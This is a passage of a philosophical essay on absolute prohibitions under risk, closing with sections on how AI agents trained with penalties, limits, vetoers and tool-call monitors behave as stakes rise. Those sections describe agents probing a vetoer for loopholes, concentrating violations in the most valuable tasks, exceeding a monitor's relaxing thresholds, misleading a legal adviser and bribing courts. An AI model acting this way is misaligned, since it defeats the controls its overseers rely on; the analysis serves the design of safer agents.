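Smith mentions another way to treat some risks as negligible but does not pursue it. The agent could keep the probabilities as they are and change the ranking, so that a very small disadvantage on the first score no longer decides which option ranks higher. This solves the problem of the pills, because the first score already adds up the risks from every way of killing someone. Ten poisoned pills carry a total risk of one in a million however the agent lists them. Boris and Doris also get the same verdict if the score measures the probability of killing at least one person, although the score then doesn't reflect how many people might die.

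The tolerance could apply to the difference in risk between two options. If every option is dangerous, a risk of 20.0001% is hardly worse than a risk of 20%, and it would be odd if no benefit could justify the extra risk. Suppose an agent has three options and a tolerance of one percentage point. When two risks differ by less than this, the agent chooses the option with the larger benefit. Otherwise, it chooses the one with the lower risk.

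| Option | Risk of a violation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0 |
| B | 0.8% | 10 |
| C | 1.6% | 20 |

The agent prefers B to A, because the risks differ by only 0.8 points and B has the larger benefit. It prefers C to B for the same reason. But C is 1.6 points riskier than A, so it prefers A to C. Whichever option it picks, it prefers another. The psychologist Amos Tversky analysed this pattern in "Intransitivity of Preferences" (1969) and called this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder.

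The circle is especially bad for an absolutist. If someone keeps offering the agent a slightly better but slightly riskier option than the one it has, it will accept every time. After 125 steps of 0.8 percentage points, it will have agreed to a violation that is certain to occur. Any improvement is enough when the risks are close, so if each step adds one cent, the agent will knowingly violate the prohibition for 1.25 euros, although it would have refused that offer if it had come first. A rule that weighed the violation heavily against the benefits would protect the victim much better.

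The agent could compare every option with the least risky one available. Given A, B and C, it would then consider only A and B, which are within one point of the lowest risk, and choose B. Without A, B would have the lowest risk, and the agent would choose C. Removing an option it would not have chosen changes its choice between the other two. This violates contraction consistency, another axiom that the Stanford Encyclopedia lists for expected utility theory. The axiom requires a permissible option to remain permissible when some alternatives are removed.

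Measuring the tolerance from zero is safer. Any total risk below 1% then counts as no risk, and the agent compares higher risks exactly. The agent prefers B to A, and both to C, so its preferences don't form a circle. Barrington's rounding also avoids the circle, because the agent rounds each option's risk before comparing the options. But measuring from zero brings back a fixed cut-off, above which the smallest difference in risk still outweighs any benefit.

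### Whether the cut-off brings weighing back

If the cut-off stays the same whatever the benefit, it does not bring back the weighing of risks against benefits. No finite weight can match a fixed cut-off as long as the number of headaches has no limit.

But Lee-Stronach and Smith both allow the cut-off to vary with the context, including the moral stakes and the time and resources available. If the stakes include the benefits of acting, this concession is enough to make the critics' case. Suppose the cut-off is one in 5 million when one person has a headache and rises in proportion to the number of people in pain. With a million headaches it is one in five. With 5 million it reaches 100%, and the agent may kill someone to relieve them. This rule gives a death the weight of 5 million headaches, although the lexicographic ranking was supposed to ensure that no number of headaches could outweigh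 a death.

An absolutist can keep benefits from affecting the cut-off by making it depend only on the harm the agent might do, so that a risk of killing a thousand people has a stricter limit than a risk of killing one. Time pressure is harder to separate from benefits. Doctors are often in a hurry because a patient urgently needs help, so a cut-off that relaxes in emergencies will tend to relax when there is most to gain. A standard of "appropriate precautions" has the same problem, because people usually judge what is appropriate partly by how burdensome the precautions would be. An absolutist who wants to exclude benefits would have to settle the standard in advance and keep to it even when the precautions turn out to be very burdensome.

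Critics can also object that negligible risks add up. If 10 million people each drive to a pharmacy, they relieve 10 million headaches and kill one person on average. Anyone who permits all these drives seems to accept that exchange. But a weighing agent that accepted it would also kill one person outright to relieve 10 million headaches, while an agent with a fixed cut-off would refuse. The killing has the same expected results as the drives, so the absolutist needs a reason to care about how the death comes about as well as how probable it is.

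## Replacing probability with intention, knowledge or normality

Wherever an absolutist sets a probability cut-off, someone can ask why it isn't slightly higher, or divide a large risk into parts that fall below it. Some deontologists avoid these problems by making whether a prohibition applies depend not on a probability threshold but on what the agent intends, what the agent knows, or whether a violation would be a normal result of the act.

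### The indifferent bomber

Absolutists who appeal to intention usually rely on the doctrine of double effect. In its absolutist form, the doctrine forbids intentionally harming innocent people whatever the benefit, but sometimes permits harm that the agent foresees but does not intend. For example, a pilot who attacks an arms factory may expect to kill civilians nearby without intending to. Huemer explains that focusing on intention might make zero risk tolerance workable. Even though the pilot cannot be certain that no civilians will die, he can perhaps be certain of his own intentions, and therefore that he is obeying the rule.

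Frank Jackson and Michael Smith replied that people can be wrong about their own intentions. Huemer thinks a defender could answer this by limiting the rule to conscious intentions, but he raises a more serious objection. Suppose a pilot bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering. He is virtually certain to kill many innocent people, though ending the war early will save more. This is the textbook example of what the doctrine forbids. But the pilot says he never intended to harm innocent people, because he didn't care whether his victims were innocent. If everyone in the city had been a combatant, his plan would have worked just as well and he would have had the same reason to bomb it.

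A defender will answer that the pilot intentionally killed people he had good reason to believe were innocent, which is enough to violate the rule. Huemer agrees that the doctrine must mean this, but this reading brings back the original problem. If a target has a 5% chance of being innocent, the pilot's intention to kill him doesn't settle whether the rule forbids it. An absolutist could forbid all intentional killing, but that would rule out killing an attacker in self-defence, which most absolutists allow.

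Intention also seems to matter less than the doctrine implies. Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, imagines a man whose toaster is broken. Someone offers to make him toast if he plays Russian roulette on his sleeping neighbour, with a revolver picked at random from 100,000, only one of which contains a bullet. He accepts because he wants the toast, and has no wish to endanger the neighbour. Another man switches on his toaster purely to expose his neighbour to the tiny risk of a fire. What the first man does is far worse, even though his motive is better. It would be right to stop him by force, whereas breaking the second man's fingers to keep him from his toaster would be outrageous.

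### A forgotten promise

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, also starts from intentional action, but holds that someone who knowingly kills breaks a rule against killing even if the death was not the aim. The bomber's defence therefore fails if he knows that the people below are innocent.

Tenenbaum mainly argues against the idea that a moral theory must account for risk by multiplying a value by a probability, as a weighing rule does. Multiplying this way makes sense for people who want to produce as much of something as possible, such as investors comparing expected returns. But a deontologist who thinks lying is wrong because it is disrespectful is not trying to minimize the total amount of disrespect in the world. That view doesn't imply that a 10% risk of deceiving someone is a tenth as disrespectful as a lie, or that it is disrespectful at all.

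Tenenbaum's alternative runs roughly as follows.

1. Moral rules apply to kinds of intentional act, such as killing someone or keeping a promise, and not to outcomes.
2. What people can do intentionally usually depends on what they know.
3. Someone who lacks the relevant knowledge therefore has different acts to choose from, not the same acts with probabilities attached.
4. So there is no fixed value of the original act to multiply by a probability.

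For example, suppose a man remembers making his wife a promise but not what he promised. There is a 30% chance that he promised to buy yogurt, and every other possibility is less likely. Buying yogurt therefore has the highest expected value in kept promises, but Tenenbaum denies that he has to buy it. The man must try to find out what he promised. If he can't, and his forgetting was not his fault, he can no longer keep the promise intentionally and the duty lapses, as it would if he had promised someone a lift and his car had broken down. He may still owe his wife an apology. He may also buy yogurt to reduce the chance of letting her down, but that is a different act from keeping his promise.

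This is convincing when the chance is 30%, but at 95% it is hard to believe that he could come home empty-handed because he didn't quite know. Tenenbaum still allows for risk, and suggests that separate rules govern risky acts. One rule might forbid killing, another might forbid endangering a life except for a very significant good, and a third might permit trivial risks for small goods. The second rule would allow a high-speed chase to stop a murderer, but not to get an apology from a driver who cut in.

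Tenenbaum argues against reading these rules as covering high, medium and low probabilities of death. In one example, a below-average driver is also an extremely bad shot. A passenger might be more likely to die in his car on the way home than if he fired a few bullets at the passenger from ten metres away. Still, shooting at people endangers them in a way that giving them a lift does not.

The rule against endangering people is not absolute, though, because a good enough purpose justifies breaking it. If an act that will probably kill someone counts only as endangering them, a large benefit could justify it. How much an absolute rule against killing protects people therefore depends on how much an agent has to know before an act counts as killing.

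### Knowledge and lotteries

In *Duty and knowledge*, Isaacs (2014) made knowledge part of the rule. Tenenbaum describes the proposal as combining deontology with knowledge-first epistemology, which takes knowledge as basic instead of defining it in terms of belief and evidence. Lee-Stronach notes that Isaacs did not ultimately endorse it.

Lotteries suggest that knowledge is not the same as high probability. Suppose you hold one ticket in a fair lottery of 10 million. The probability that it will lose is 99.99999%. Hill and Schechter, in *Hawthorne's Lottery Puzzle and the Nature of Belief*, report John Hawthorne's observation that people are reluctant to say that anyone knows such a ticket will lose. But most people would say that you know your ticket has lost once you have read the winning number in a newspaper, although newspapers probably misprint numbers more often than once in 10 million.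 If ordinary usage is right, an agent can know the less probable of two things without knowing the more probable one. Hill and Schechter are tempted to reject the ordinary judgment about the lottery ticket, so the example is not decisive.

A prohibition on killing based on knowledge can forbid acts that the agent knows will kill someone, or it can forbid any act unless the agent knows that it won't kill anyone. The table applies both rules to a short drive and to two buttons connected to the lottery, assuming that nobody knows in advance which tickets will lose.

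| Act | Chance of killing someone | Forbidden if you know it will kill | Forbidden unless you know it won't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button that kills a bystander unless your ticket wins | 99.99999% | Not forbidden | Forbidden |
| Press a button that kills a bystander only if your ticket wins | 1 in 10 million | Not forbidden | Forbidden |
| Take a short drive | 1 in 10 million | Not forbidden | Not forbidden |

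The first rule lets an agent press a button that is almost certain to kill. An absolutist could add a rule against endangering people, but that rule would have to be absolute too. Otherwise, a large enough benefit would justify pressing the button. The second rule avoids this problem, but it forbids pressing the other button even if that would save a million lives.

Tenenbaum suggests a rule of the second kind for self-defence. You may kill a culpable aggressor, and all other killing is absolutely forbidden, so you may shoot only if you know that your target is an aggressor. This changes the verdict on Jackson and Smith's two skiers, each of whom has a 4% chance of being unaware of the avalanche he is about to cause. If that doubt prevents you from knowing that they are attackers, you may shoot neither. This avoids the odd result that you may shoot either one but not both, but 20 people will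 die because of a 4% doubt about each skier.

Tenenbaum holds that people usually can know that they aren't killing anyone, which is why the second rule permits the drive. The drive has the same probability of killing someone as pressing the button in the row above, and could have the same benefits, but the second rule forbids pressing the button. No weighing rule can give both verdicts, because it depends only on probability and benefit, and a fixed probability threshold can't give both either.

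A rule that depends on knowledge can reward ignorance, as a fixed cut-off does. If hosts must cook a vegetarian meal only when they know that a guest is vegetarian, a meat-loving host can avoid the duty by not asking. Tenenbaum therefore rejects putting knowledge into the rule. The host's duty is to serve a vegetarian meal if the guest is vegetarian. Nobody can do that intentionally without finding out whether the guest is vegetarian, so the host has to ask.

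Requiring knowledge also determines how much the host must investigate, whereas the fixed cut-off needed a separate rule for that. Learning that the guest has lived all her life in Texas makes it likely that she eats meat, but the host still doesn't know. Once she has said what she eats, phoning her friends to check would waste time. An AI agent with a disputed transfer of customer records would likewise have to ask the lawyer, however much the transfer was worth.

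Knowledge does not completely solve the problem of repeated risks. A soldier might know, each time he fires, that his target is a culpable aggressor, and also know that over a long war he will probably make a mistake. Tenenbaum accepts that a series of permissible acts can be impermissible as a whole. In one example, an employee brings a dog to a large office where one unidentified colleague is allergic to dogs. The colleague is in danger only if stuck in a lift with the dog, so the risk is tiny. Then the employee becomes the lift operator. Each trip is as safe as before, but bringing the dog every day is now riskier because there are so many trips. Tenenbaum compares this to someone who sensibly cycles to a concert but decides against cycling to work every day for ten years. The comparison is a good one, but we can't tell from it how many days with the dog are too many.

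### Outcomes that need explaining

Martin Smith explains the difference between the button and the drive without relying on knowledge. He starts with his pile of 10 million pills, one of them poisoned. In his account, giving a friend a pill from this pile is exactly as likely to kill someone as the drive to the pharmacy. But if the drive killed someone, there would have to be some explanation, perhaps that the driver fainted or that someone had tampered with the brakes. If your friend got the poisoned pill, nothing would need explaining, because that pill had to be somewhere in the pile and you picked one at random.

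Smith calls an outcome abnormal to the extent that it would need special explanation. The more abnormal an outcome is, the lower its "normic risk". The agent uses abnormality to decide which outcomes to ignore, but still uses probabilities to compare options in the usual way. When lives take priority over headaches, the agent may ignore a fatal accident on the drive but must count the poisoned pill, so no number of headaches could justify handing one over.

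This also solves the problem of dividing outcomes, because abnormality does not add up as probability does. Smith gives the most normal outcomes a rank of 0, the next most normal a rank of 1, and so on. A group of outcomes has the lowest rank of any outcome in it. If ten of the pills are poisoned, picking any particular one of them has a rank of 0, so picking one of the ten does too. However finely the agent divides an outcome, at least one part is as normal as the whole, so the agent cannot ignore a risk by splitting it up.

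However, a larger pile makes no difference either. If it contained a trillion pills, handing one over would be 100,000 times less likely to kill than the drive, but picking the poisoned one would still need no explanation. The agent would have to withhold the pill even if it could cure a billion headaches. For lottery-like risks, Smith's rule is as demanding as zero risk tolerance.

That strictness seems right for Russian roulette. In the 2024 paper, Smith argues that people have a right not to be exposed to a high normic risk of harm. Making toast carries perhaps a one in a billion risk of killing a neighbour, but a death would need a good deal of explanation, such as faulty wiring and a failure to raise the alarm. A death from roulette would need no explanation, however many revolvers there were, even if there were enough to make the probability of killing lower than for toast. No probability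 threshold could then permit the toast and forbid the roulette. Smith claims that no amount of pleasure can justify infringing the right, but not that the right is absolute. One tentative rationale is that people are not fully responsible for deaths that also depend on unforeseen outside causes.

The same right can permit acts that will probably harm someone. A landowner needs to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in a pond that he shares with a neighbour, the neighbour has a one in 1,000 chance of harmful exposure. If he dumps it in a river, each of a million people downstream has an independent one in a million chance, so the chance that at least one of them will be harmed is about 63%. High fences and trespassing laws keep people away from the river, so any exposure there would need special explanation, whereas the neighbour uses the pond in the normal way. On Smith's view, dumping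 the chemical in the river may infringe nobody's rights, while dumping it in the pond infringes the neighbour's.

Smith accepts this, and suggests that anyone who thinks the river is always worse should look outside rights for the reason. He also mentions that we could recognise a right against high probabilities of harm alongside the normic one. But that right would not protect the people downstream, because each of them faces only a one in a million risk. Protecting them would take an ordinary probability threshold that limits the chance of at least one person being harmed.

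### Thresholds that remain

Smith's right also needs a threshold for how abnormal a harm must be before it is permissible to risk it. If that threshold were high enough, making toast would violate the right again. The thresholds in Tenenbaum's view are less obvious, but there must be some amount of evidence at which a person comes to know that a target is an aggressor, and some level of danger at which a risk stops being trivial.

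Tenenbaum answers that these are differences in kind with vague boundaries. Suppose you could shoot an attacker, but the bullet would very probably hit a bystander who is running towards its path. Aiming a millimetre to one side would make this slightly less likely. If there were a precise cut-off, at some point a millimetre would turn a forbidden shot into a permissible one, which is hard to believe. But if no millimetre ever makes a difference, then no number of them does, and you could not shoot even with the bystander well out of the way. Tenenbaum recognises the difficulty and suggests that there may be no definite answer in borderline cases, or that the answer may depend on which other shots are available. A vague threshold is still a threshold, though it is easier to believe in than one at exactly 5%.

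Whether benefits can move the threshold matters more for the collapse argument. In another of Tenenbaum's examples, a man charges children $20 to pet his llama, which he knows does not spit. He then learns that one girl has an allergy to llama saliva so severe that being spat on would leave her in agony for life. It now seems wrong to let her pet the llama, although his evidence about the animal has not changed. A critic will say that the probability must have mattered all along. Tenenbaum replies that when so much is at stake, the owner may no longer know that the llama won't spit.

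An absolutist can accept this as long as only the possible harm affects what the owner knows. But some epistemologists hold that people know something only if their evidence is good enough to act on, given everything at stake. Suppose the girl's parents offered $20 million instead of $20. If the benefit counts, weaker evidence would be good enough to act on, so a large enough payment could remove the obstacle to knowing that the llama won't spit. The threshold would then rise with the benefit, as the collapse argument requires. This seems a good reason to reject that account of knowledge, at least for use in a prohibition, since the offer isn't evidence about whether the llama will spit.

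### Mental states in criminal law

Criminal law already combines a test of knowledge with the weighing of risks. Section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute adopted in 1962 as a model for US states, distinguishes four mental states: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. A person knowingly causes a death if he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it. For offences that require knowledge of an existing fact, being aware that the fact is highly probable is enough, unless the person actually believes it is false. This makes it harder to escape liability by deliberately not checking, as the meat-loving host did. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that grossly departs from how a law-abiding person would act in the same situation.

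The definition of recklessness requires weighing an act's benefits, whereas the definition of knowledge leaves them out. In a case from Lazar (2017), Allie, a demolition worker, is about to knock down a building so that developers can use the land. Her team has checked it and heard nothing, but there is still a 1% chance that someone is inside. If she knew that someone was inside and was practically certain that the demolition would kill him, she would be killing him knowingly, whatever the developers planned to build. At 1%, whether she is reckless depends partly on what the demolition would achieve. A risk that would be unjustifiable for the sake of finishing a day early might be justifiable if the building were about to collapse onto a busy street.

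Lazar argues that killing an innocent person is more seriously wrong when the risk was higher. The Code's penalties reflect something like this, since a knowing killing is normally murder and a reckless one is usually manslaughter. But its definition of knowledge is closer to a probability threshold than Tenenbaum's is. Someone who pressed the button that kills unless a lottery ticket wins would be practically certain of causing a death, and so would act knowingly under the Code, even if philosophers hesitated to call this knowledge. The Code gives no figure for practical certainty, so courts have to decide how close to certain is enough.

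The Code does not absolutely prohibit knowingly causing harm either. Section 3.02 gives a general defence to people who believe their conduct is necessary to avoid a greater harm than the one the law aims to prevent, and it can apply even when they break the law knowingly. An absolutist could adopt the Code's mental states without this defence. Benefits could then justify some risks of killing, but never a killing that the agent was practically certain to cause. A 90% chance of killing someone could still be justified, so an absolutist who wanted to forbid that too would need a lower threshold.

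## How AI agents with prohibitions behave when the stakes rise

A court can decide what counts as practically certain case by case, but the developer of an AI agent has to decide in advance how the agent will treat a possible violation. The developer often instils this behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. This training produces a policy, which determines what the agent does in each situation.

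A developer can add a prohibition in two main ways. One is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward each time it violates the prohibition, which makes the agent follow a weighing rule with the penalty as its weight. The other is to set a fixed probability threshold for violations and look for the policy that earns the most reward within that limit. The two methods can produce the same behaviour on every task the developer tries and very different behaviour on a more valuable one.

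### Three policies

Suppose an agent can do no work (policy A), work cautiously (policy B) or cut corners (policy C). In the table, each policy's score is its average reward minus the penalty times the probability of a violation.

| Policy | Reward | Probability of a violation | Score with a penalty of 100 | Score with a penalty of 500 | Score with a penalty of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
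| B | 10 | 1% | 9 | 5 | −10 |
| C | 50 | 20% | 30 | −50 | −350 |

A limit of 5% rules out C, so the agent picks B, which earns more than A. A penalty of 500 also leads to B. With a penalty of 100, the agent picks C, and with a penalty of 2,000, it does nothing. B scores higher than C when the penalty is above 40 / 0.19, or about 211, and higher than A when the penalty is below 1,000, so any penalty between those figures leads to the same choice as the limit.

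Suppose the work becomes ten times as valuable, while a violation stays just as bad. The rewards are now 0, 100 and 500. With a penalty of 500, B scores 95 and C scores 400, so the agent switches to C and becomes twenty times as likely to break the law. With the limit, it still picks B. The developer could make the penalized agent choose B again by raising the penalty to between about 2,105 and 10,000. But with a penalty that large, the agent would have refused to work for the old rewards, so no single penalty leads to B in both cases.

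### Turning a limit into a penalty

A critic could try to revive the collapse argument with a standard mathematical method for turning limits into penalties. To maximise the reward R while keeping the probability P of a violation at or below 5%, one uses the expression R − λ × (P − 0.05), where λ is a non-negative number called a Lagrange multiplier. For any given λ, the term 0.05λ is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximises the expression also maximises R − λP, which is the score with a penalty of λ. One then finds the λ that makes the expression's maximum value as low as possible. In the original example, this λ is about 211, where B and C tie, and that maximum is about 18.4.

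But the best policy within the limit, B, earns only 10. Mathematicians call the difference of 8.4 a duality gap. It disappears if the agent can choose between policies at random. An agent that chooses C with a probability of about 21%, and B otherwise, has exactly a 5% chance of breaking the law and earns 18.4 on average. In "Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap" (2019), Santiago Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap disappears for a broad class of problems when agents can randomise, provided that some policy stays strictly within the limits.

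This theorem supports the critic's argument less than it seems to, because λ depends on the rewards. When the work becomes ten times as valuable, λ rises from about 211 to about 2,105. Each problem has a suitable weight, but the collapse argument needs one weight that works for all of them. Even the right λ doesn't determine which option the agent chooses. With a penalty of exactly 40 / 0.19, B and C have the same score, so the agent has no reason not to choose C every time and run a 20% risk.

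Randomising also brings back the problem of the ten-sided die. The agent stays within the limit before it chooses a policy, but about one time in five it then follows a policy that the limit was supposed to exclude. If the developer forbids randomising, some limits have no matching penalty. For example, if B earned 2 instead of 10, an agent under the limit would still choose B, which is better than doing nothing. But B would score higher than C only with a penalty above about 253, and higher than A only with a penalty below 200, so no penalty would lead the agent to choose B.

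### Limits in training and in use

Developers can let training find the multiplier. Training raises the penalty while the agent breaks the rule more often than the limit allows, and lowers it while the agent breaks it less often. If rewards grow during training, the penalty grows with them. But the adjustment stops when training ends. An agent that has only seen tasks worth 50 may later receive one worth 500, and nothing guarantees that it will behave as if the penalty had risen too.

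If a limit on the probability of breaking the law applies to the average over all tasks, an agent can meet a 5% limit by obeying the law in 95 tasks out of 100 and knowingly breaking it in the five most valuable. The agent then breaks the prohibition just when the stakes are highest. A developer who wants a real prohibition has to apply the limit to each task separately.

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, keep the prohibition out of the reward. They imagine a home care robot whose mission is to help someone shower, eat breakfast and take her medication as quickly as possible. The household also expects breakfast to follow the shower on most days, and medication to follow breakfast except on fasting days. Makarova and Abbas think expressing all this as bonuses and penalties has many pitfalls, so they write the norms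 as logical formulas that include probabilities. For example, a formula can require a probability of at least 0.5 that the agent reaches its goal while avoiding a pit. Their algorithm then looks for a policy that earns more reward and still satisfies the formula. The policy it finds may be better only than similar ones, so the agent might miss a more rewarding policy that is also permissible.

Whether a policy satisfies such a formula depends on what the agent does and how its surroundings respond, not on the rewards, so multiplying the rewards by ten doesn't change which policies are permissible. Makarova and Abbas also consider only policies without randomisation, so their limits need not correspond to any penalty.

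They admit that a figure like 0.5 may look arbitrary, but reply that engineers often derive such figures from component failure rates and a wider argument about what is acceptable. This is a fair answer for a robot's brakes but less helpful for legal rules. A developer can learn from a failure rate how often an agent will break the law, but someone still has to decide how often is acceptable.

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compares both approaches in a simulated rescue. A vehicle has orders to rescue a particular person before a deadline, and it may come across other people in danger. Entering hazardous areas breaks a norm and takes extra time. The "utilitarian" agent adds 100 points for each person rescued and 50 for each person on board. It subtracts 100 for each death, and further points for time and exposure to hazards. Other things being equal, it will make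 a detour to pick someone up if the deduction for extra time and exposure is less than 50 points. If a developer made people worth ten times as many points, the agent would accept a deduction up to ten times as large.

The "deontic" agent assigns no points to hazards. Before each step, it checks whether another available step leads to a state that the norm ranks higher. If so, it takes that step instead, regardless of how many people it could save. But if every available step leads into a hazard, it carries on with its original plan, so the norm ranks the available steps rather than absolutely prohibiting any of them. The agent also knows the hazards in advance, which leaves out the hardest part of the problem, uncertainty. An agent that is 6% sure that the next street is on fire would need a further rule.

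### A separate veto

Barrington suggests two ways to train an agent to respect an absolute prohibition. The first is to change what the developer rewards. Suppose a painkiller would relieve a patient's headache but has a 50% chance of killing him. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the developer would reward the agent each time the drug worked and punish it heavily each time the patient died. The agent would learn to avoid the drug because the average result is bad, but a sufficiently valuable cure could outweigh the same risk of death. Barrington would instead have the developer punish the agent for prescribing the drug even when it works, because the risk was too high.

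This works only if the punishment replaces the reward for the good result. If the developer subtracts 1,000 for taking an excessive risk but still adds the value of the cure, the agent will take the risk whenever the expected value of the cure exceeds 1,000. The punishment would then be a penalty again, though one that starts abruptly at the cut-off. To get a real prohibition, the developer must score every act above the cut-off lower than any permissible alternative, however much good the forbidden act would do.

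Barrington's second suggestion divides the agent into two modules. A maximiser looks for the acts that earn the most reward, but it can act only through a vetoer, which estimates the risk of a violation and blocks any act that is too risky. The vetoer can work without information about the maximiser's reward, so a larger reward can't change its standard. Barrington expects the maximiser to learn that forbidden acts are worthless, since the vetoer will always block them.

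The maximiser could also learn which forbidden acts the vetoer fails to recognise. Barrington accepts that an agent with duties will have a motive to look for loopholes in them. Suppose the vetoer lets through 1% of the plans it should block, and its mistakes are independent. A maximiser that submits 100 versions of a forbidden plan then has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If each version takes some effort to prepare, a larger reward makes it worth preparing more of them, so violations can become more common as the stakes rise even though the cut-off stays at 5%. The developer could limit the number of attempts or have a person investigate after the first few refusals.

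Barrington also gives a reason to keep the threshold fixed when an agent expects an enormous benefit. Suppose an agent concludes that it should kill millions of innocent people. Beforehand, its designers might have put the chance that they would want this at one in a million, and the chance that training had given the agent the wrong goals at 1%. On those figures, the agent's conclusion is about 10,000 times as likely to come from wrong goals as from a good reason to kill. The designers should therefore expect a well-written prohibition to improve the agent's behaviour, even if they believe some benefit could in principle justify the killing.

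This argument is strong for extreme cases, and a consequentialist could accept it. It is weaker for ordinary ones. For example, if an agent reports that a contract is worth 50 million euros, the report may well be correct.

### Permissions and hard rules

Developers can also put controls outside the agent, where its training cannot affect them. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks each call an agent makes to a tool, such as an email program or a payment service. Before the task starts, a language model turns the user's request into hard rules, for example that the agent may email only a certain address or spend at most $200 per transfer. The monitor blocks any call that breaks a rule, however useful the call might be.

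The monitor also counts the agent's tool calls, its calls that change data or contact other people, and the amount of text the agent processes. Each count has a threshold, set by default at the level that 95% of harmless past runs of similar tasks stayed within. If the agent is about to exceed a threshold, the monitor holds the call and asks the agent to reconsider. It then raises that threshold by half, to avoid interrupting the agent repeatedly at the same level of activity. After six interruptions, a threshold is more than eleven times its original level, so an agent that persists can go far beyond the original threshold without breaking a hard rule.

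Du and colleagues designed the system mainly to stop attackers who hide instructions in the material an agent reads. In their main tests, the monitor cut the average success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 from 38.7% to 16.5% on the most difficult of four benchmarks. On the other three, which used GPT-4.1, it cut the rate to at most 1.4%. The tests did not offer agents increasingly large rewards for breaking a rule.

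The hard rules can be absolute because the monitor can check them. It can read the address on an email, so it doesn't need to estimate the probability that the address is wrong. It can't directly check whether a transfer of customer records is illegal. A company could instead prohibit sending records to any server outside the European Union, and software could enforce that rule almost perfectly. The uncertainty would then be about how well the rule matches the law, since it would block some lawful transfers and allow some illegal ones. Even a rule about email addresses depends on the language model interpreting the user's request correctly.

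*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes a different scheme, in which an agent should act on its own only if it is sufficiently probable that the act is what the user meant, rests on acceptable evidence, follows a permitted procedure and falls within the agent's authority. The required probability never falls, and may rise, as the act becomes more serious. For instance, an agent might need to be 95% confident before reformatting a document and 99.9% confident before signing a contract. The permissible risk of exceeding its authority would then be 5% in the first case and 0.1% in the second.

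The collapse argument requires a threshold that permits more risk when there is more to gain, but the threshold in this scheme doesn't move that way. If a bigger contract counts as a more serious act, the agent may take less risk, which is close to Nozick's suggestion of a lower cut-off for more severe harms. Armesto and Kolb's framework is conceptual, and they have not tested it on a working agent.

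One proposed design requires the agent to ask a person for approval, or refrain, when it is not confident enough. For example, it may rebook a domestic flight in the same cabin for up to $200 more than the original fare, but needs approval for an international flight. This seems sensible for travel, but it creates a gap in a legal prohibition, since a manager could approve a risky transfer just because it was worth a lot of money. The agent alone would apply a fixed threshold, but the agent and manager together would weigh the risk against the money. Law-following AI is meant to close this gap by having the agent refuse even a manager's order.

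### Acting under legal doubt

O'Keefe's *Law-Following AI 1* (2022), an early blog post on the proposal, briefly outlines how an agent might decide whether to act. If the act is clearly illegal, the agent doesn't do it. If the act may be illegal, the agent gives all the relevant information to a legal adviser called the Counselor, which could be a human lawyer or another AI system. The agent then weighs the expected legal consequences against the benefit to its principal. If the act is neither clearly nor possibly illegal, the agent goes ahead.

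This procedure combines a fixed threshold with a weighing rule, provided that what counts as clearly illegal does not depend on the benefit. Suppose "clearly" means at least 95% likely, and breaking a certain law would cost the company 20 million euros. An act with a 60% chance of being illegal has an expected legal cost of 12 million, so the agent will do it for a benefit of 15 million, although it is probably illegal. If the chance is 95% or higher, the agent will refuse to act, whatever the benefit. The collapse argument holds for most of this procedure, because the agent weighs every act below the threshold and the prohibition covers only the clearest cases.

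O'Keefe might not accept that result. The post recommends weighting legal risks heavily, and O'Keefe wrote in a reply to a reader that substantial uncertainty might be decisive against an act. A heavy enough weight would stop the agent in this example, but a large enough benefit would still outweigh it. If substantial uncertainty always stopped the agent, the threshold would in effect be much lower than 95%, and the developer would have to specify how much uncertainty is substantial.

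The outline also gives the agent a reason to mislead its adviser, the Counselor. A favourable opinion benefits the agent more when the act is worth more, and O'Keefe warns that the agent might hide what it knows or intends. O'Keefe suggests that the Counselor base its opinion on what would happen in an ideal legal dispute in which everyone knew the relevant facts. This removes the advantage of concealing evidence from a court, but the Counselor still needs the facts to work out how the dispute would go.

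The later article by O'Keefe and colleagues treats legal doubt as a question for further research. The agent could rely on its own reading of the law, but this could lead it to very unorthodox conclusions, and an agent willing to act on them might threaten the stability of the legal system. It could instead predict how a court would decide. This ties the agent to an accepted authority, but many rules that bind the government are unlikely ever to come before a court.

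An agent that predicts court decisions must also ignore its own power to influence them. The article rules out predictions that count on bribing a judge, intimidating jurors, hiding evidence or obtaining a presidential pardon. Without this restriction, an agent that must refuse any act with at least a 5% chance of losing in court could lower that chance by paying bribes. A more valuable task would justify larger bribes, so a large enough benefit could bring almost any act under the threshold. The benefit would then determine what the agent may do, even though the threshold stayed at 5%.

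O'Keefe and colleagues ask when an AI agent should be able to take an action that it predicts may be unlawful. Their answer is "probably not 'never,'" at least for some laws, because it can be hard to tell how a law applies to particular facts and some disobedience probably helps legal systems develop. They also think obeying some laws, such as those against murder, matters much more than obeying others, such as those against jaywalking. A developer could therefore set a very low probability threshold for serious crimes and a higher one for minor rules, without raising either when the benefit is larger.

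Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, also concludes that AI systems' obedience to many laws should probably not be perfect. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws, and automatic compliance could apply rules more strictly than legislators ever expected.

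The proceedings also discuss autonomous weapons, where too much caution can be as dangerous as too little. A weapon with permissive targeting rules will kill civilians, but one that wrongly refuses to attack a lawful target may endanger soldiers who depend on it. Under a fixed threshold of 5%, a weapon must hold its fire if there is a 6% chance that the target is a civilian, whether its refusal endangers one soldier or a thousand. Someone who finds that unacceptable when a thousand soldiers are in danger wants a threshold that depends on the stakes, at least in war.

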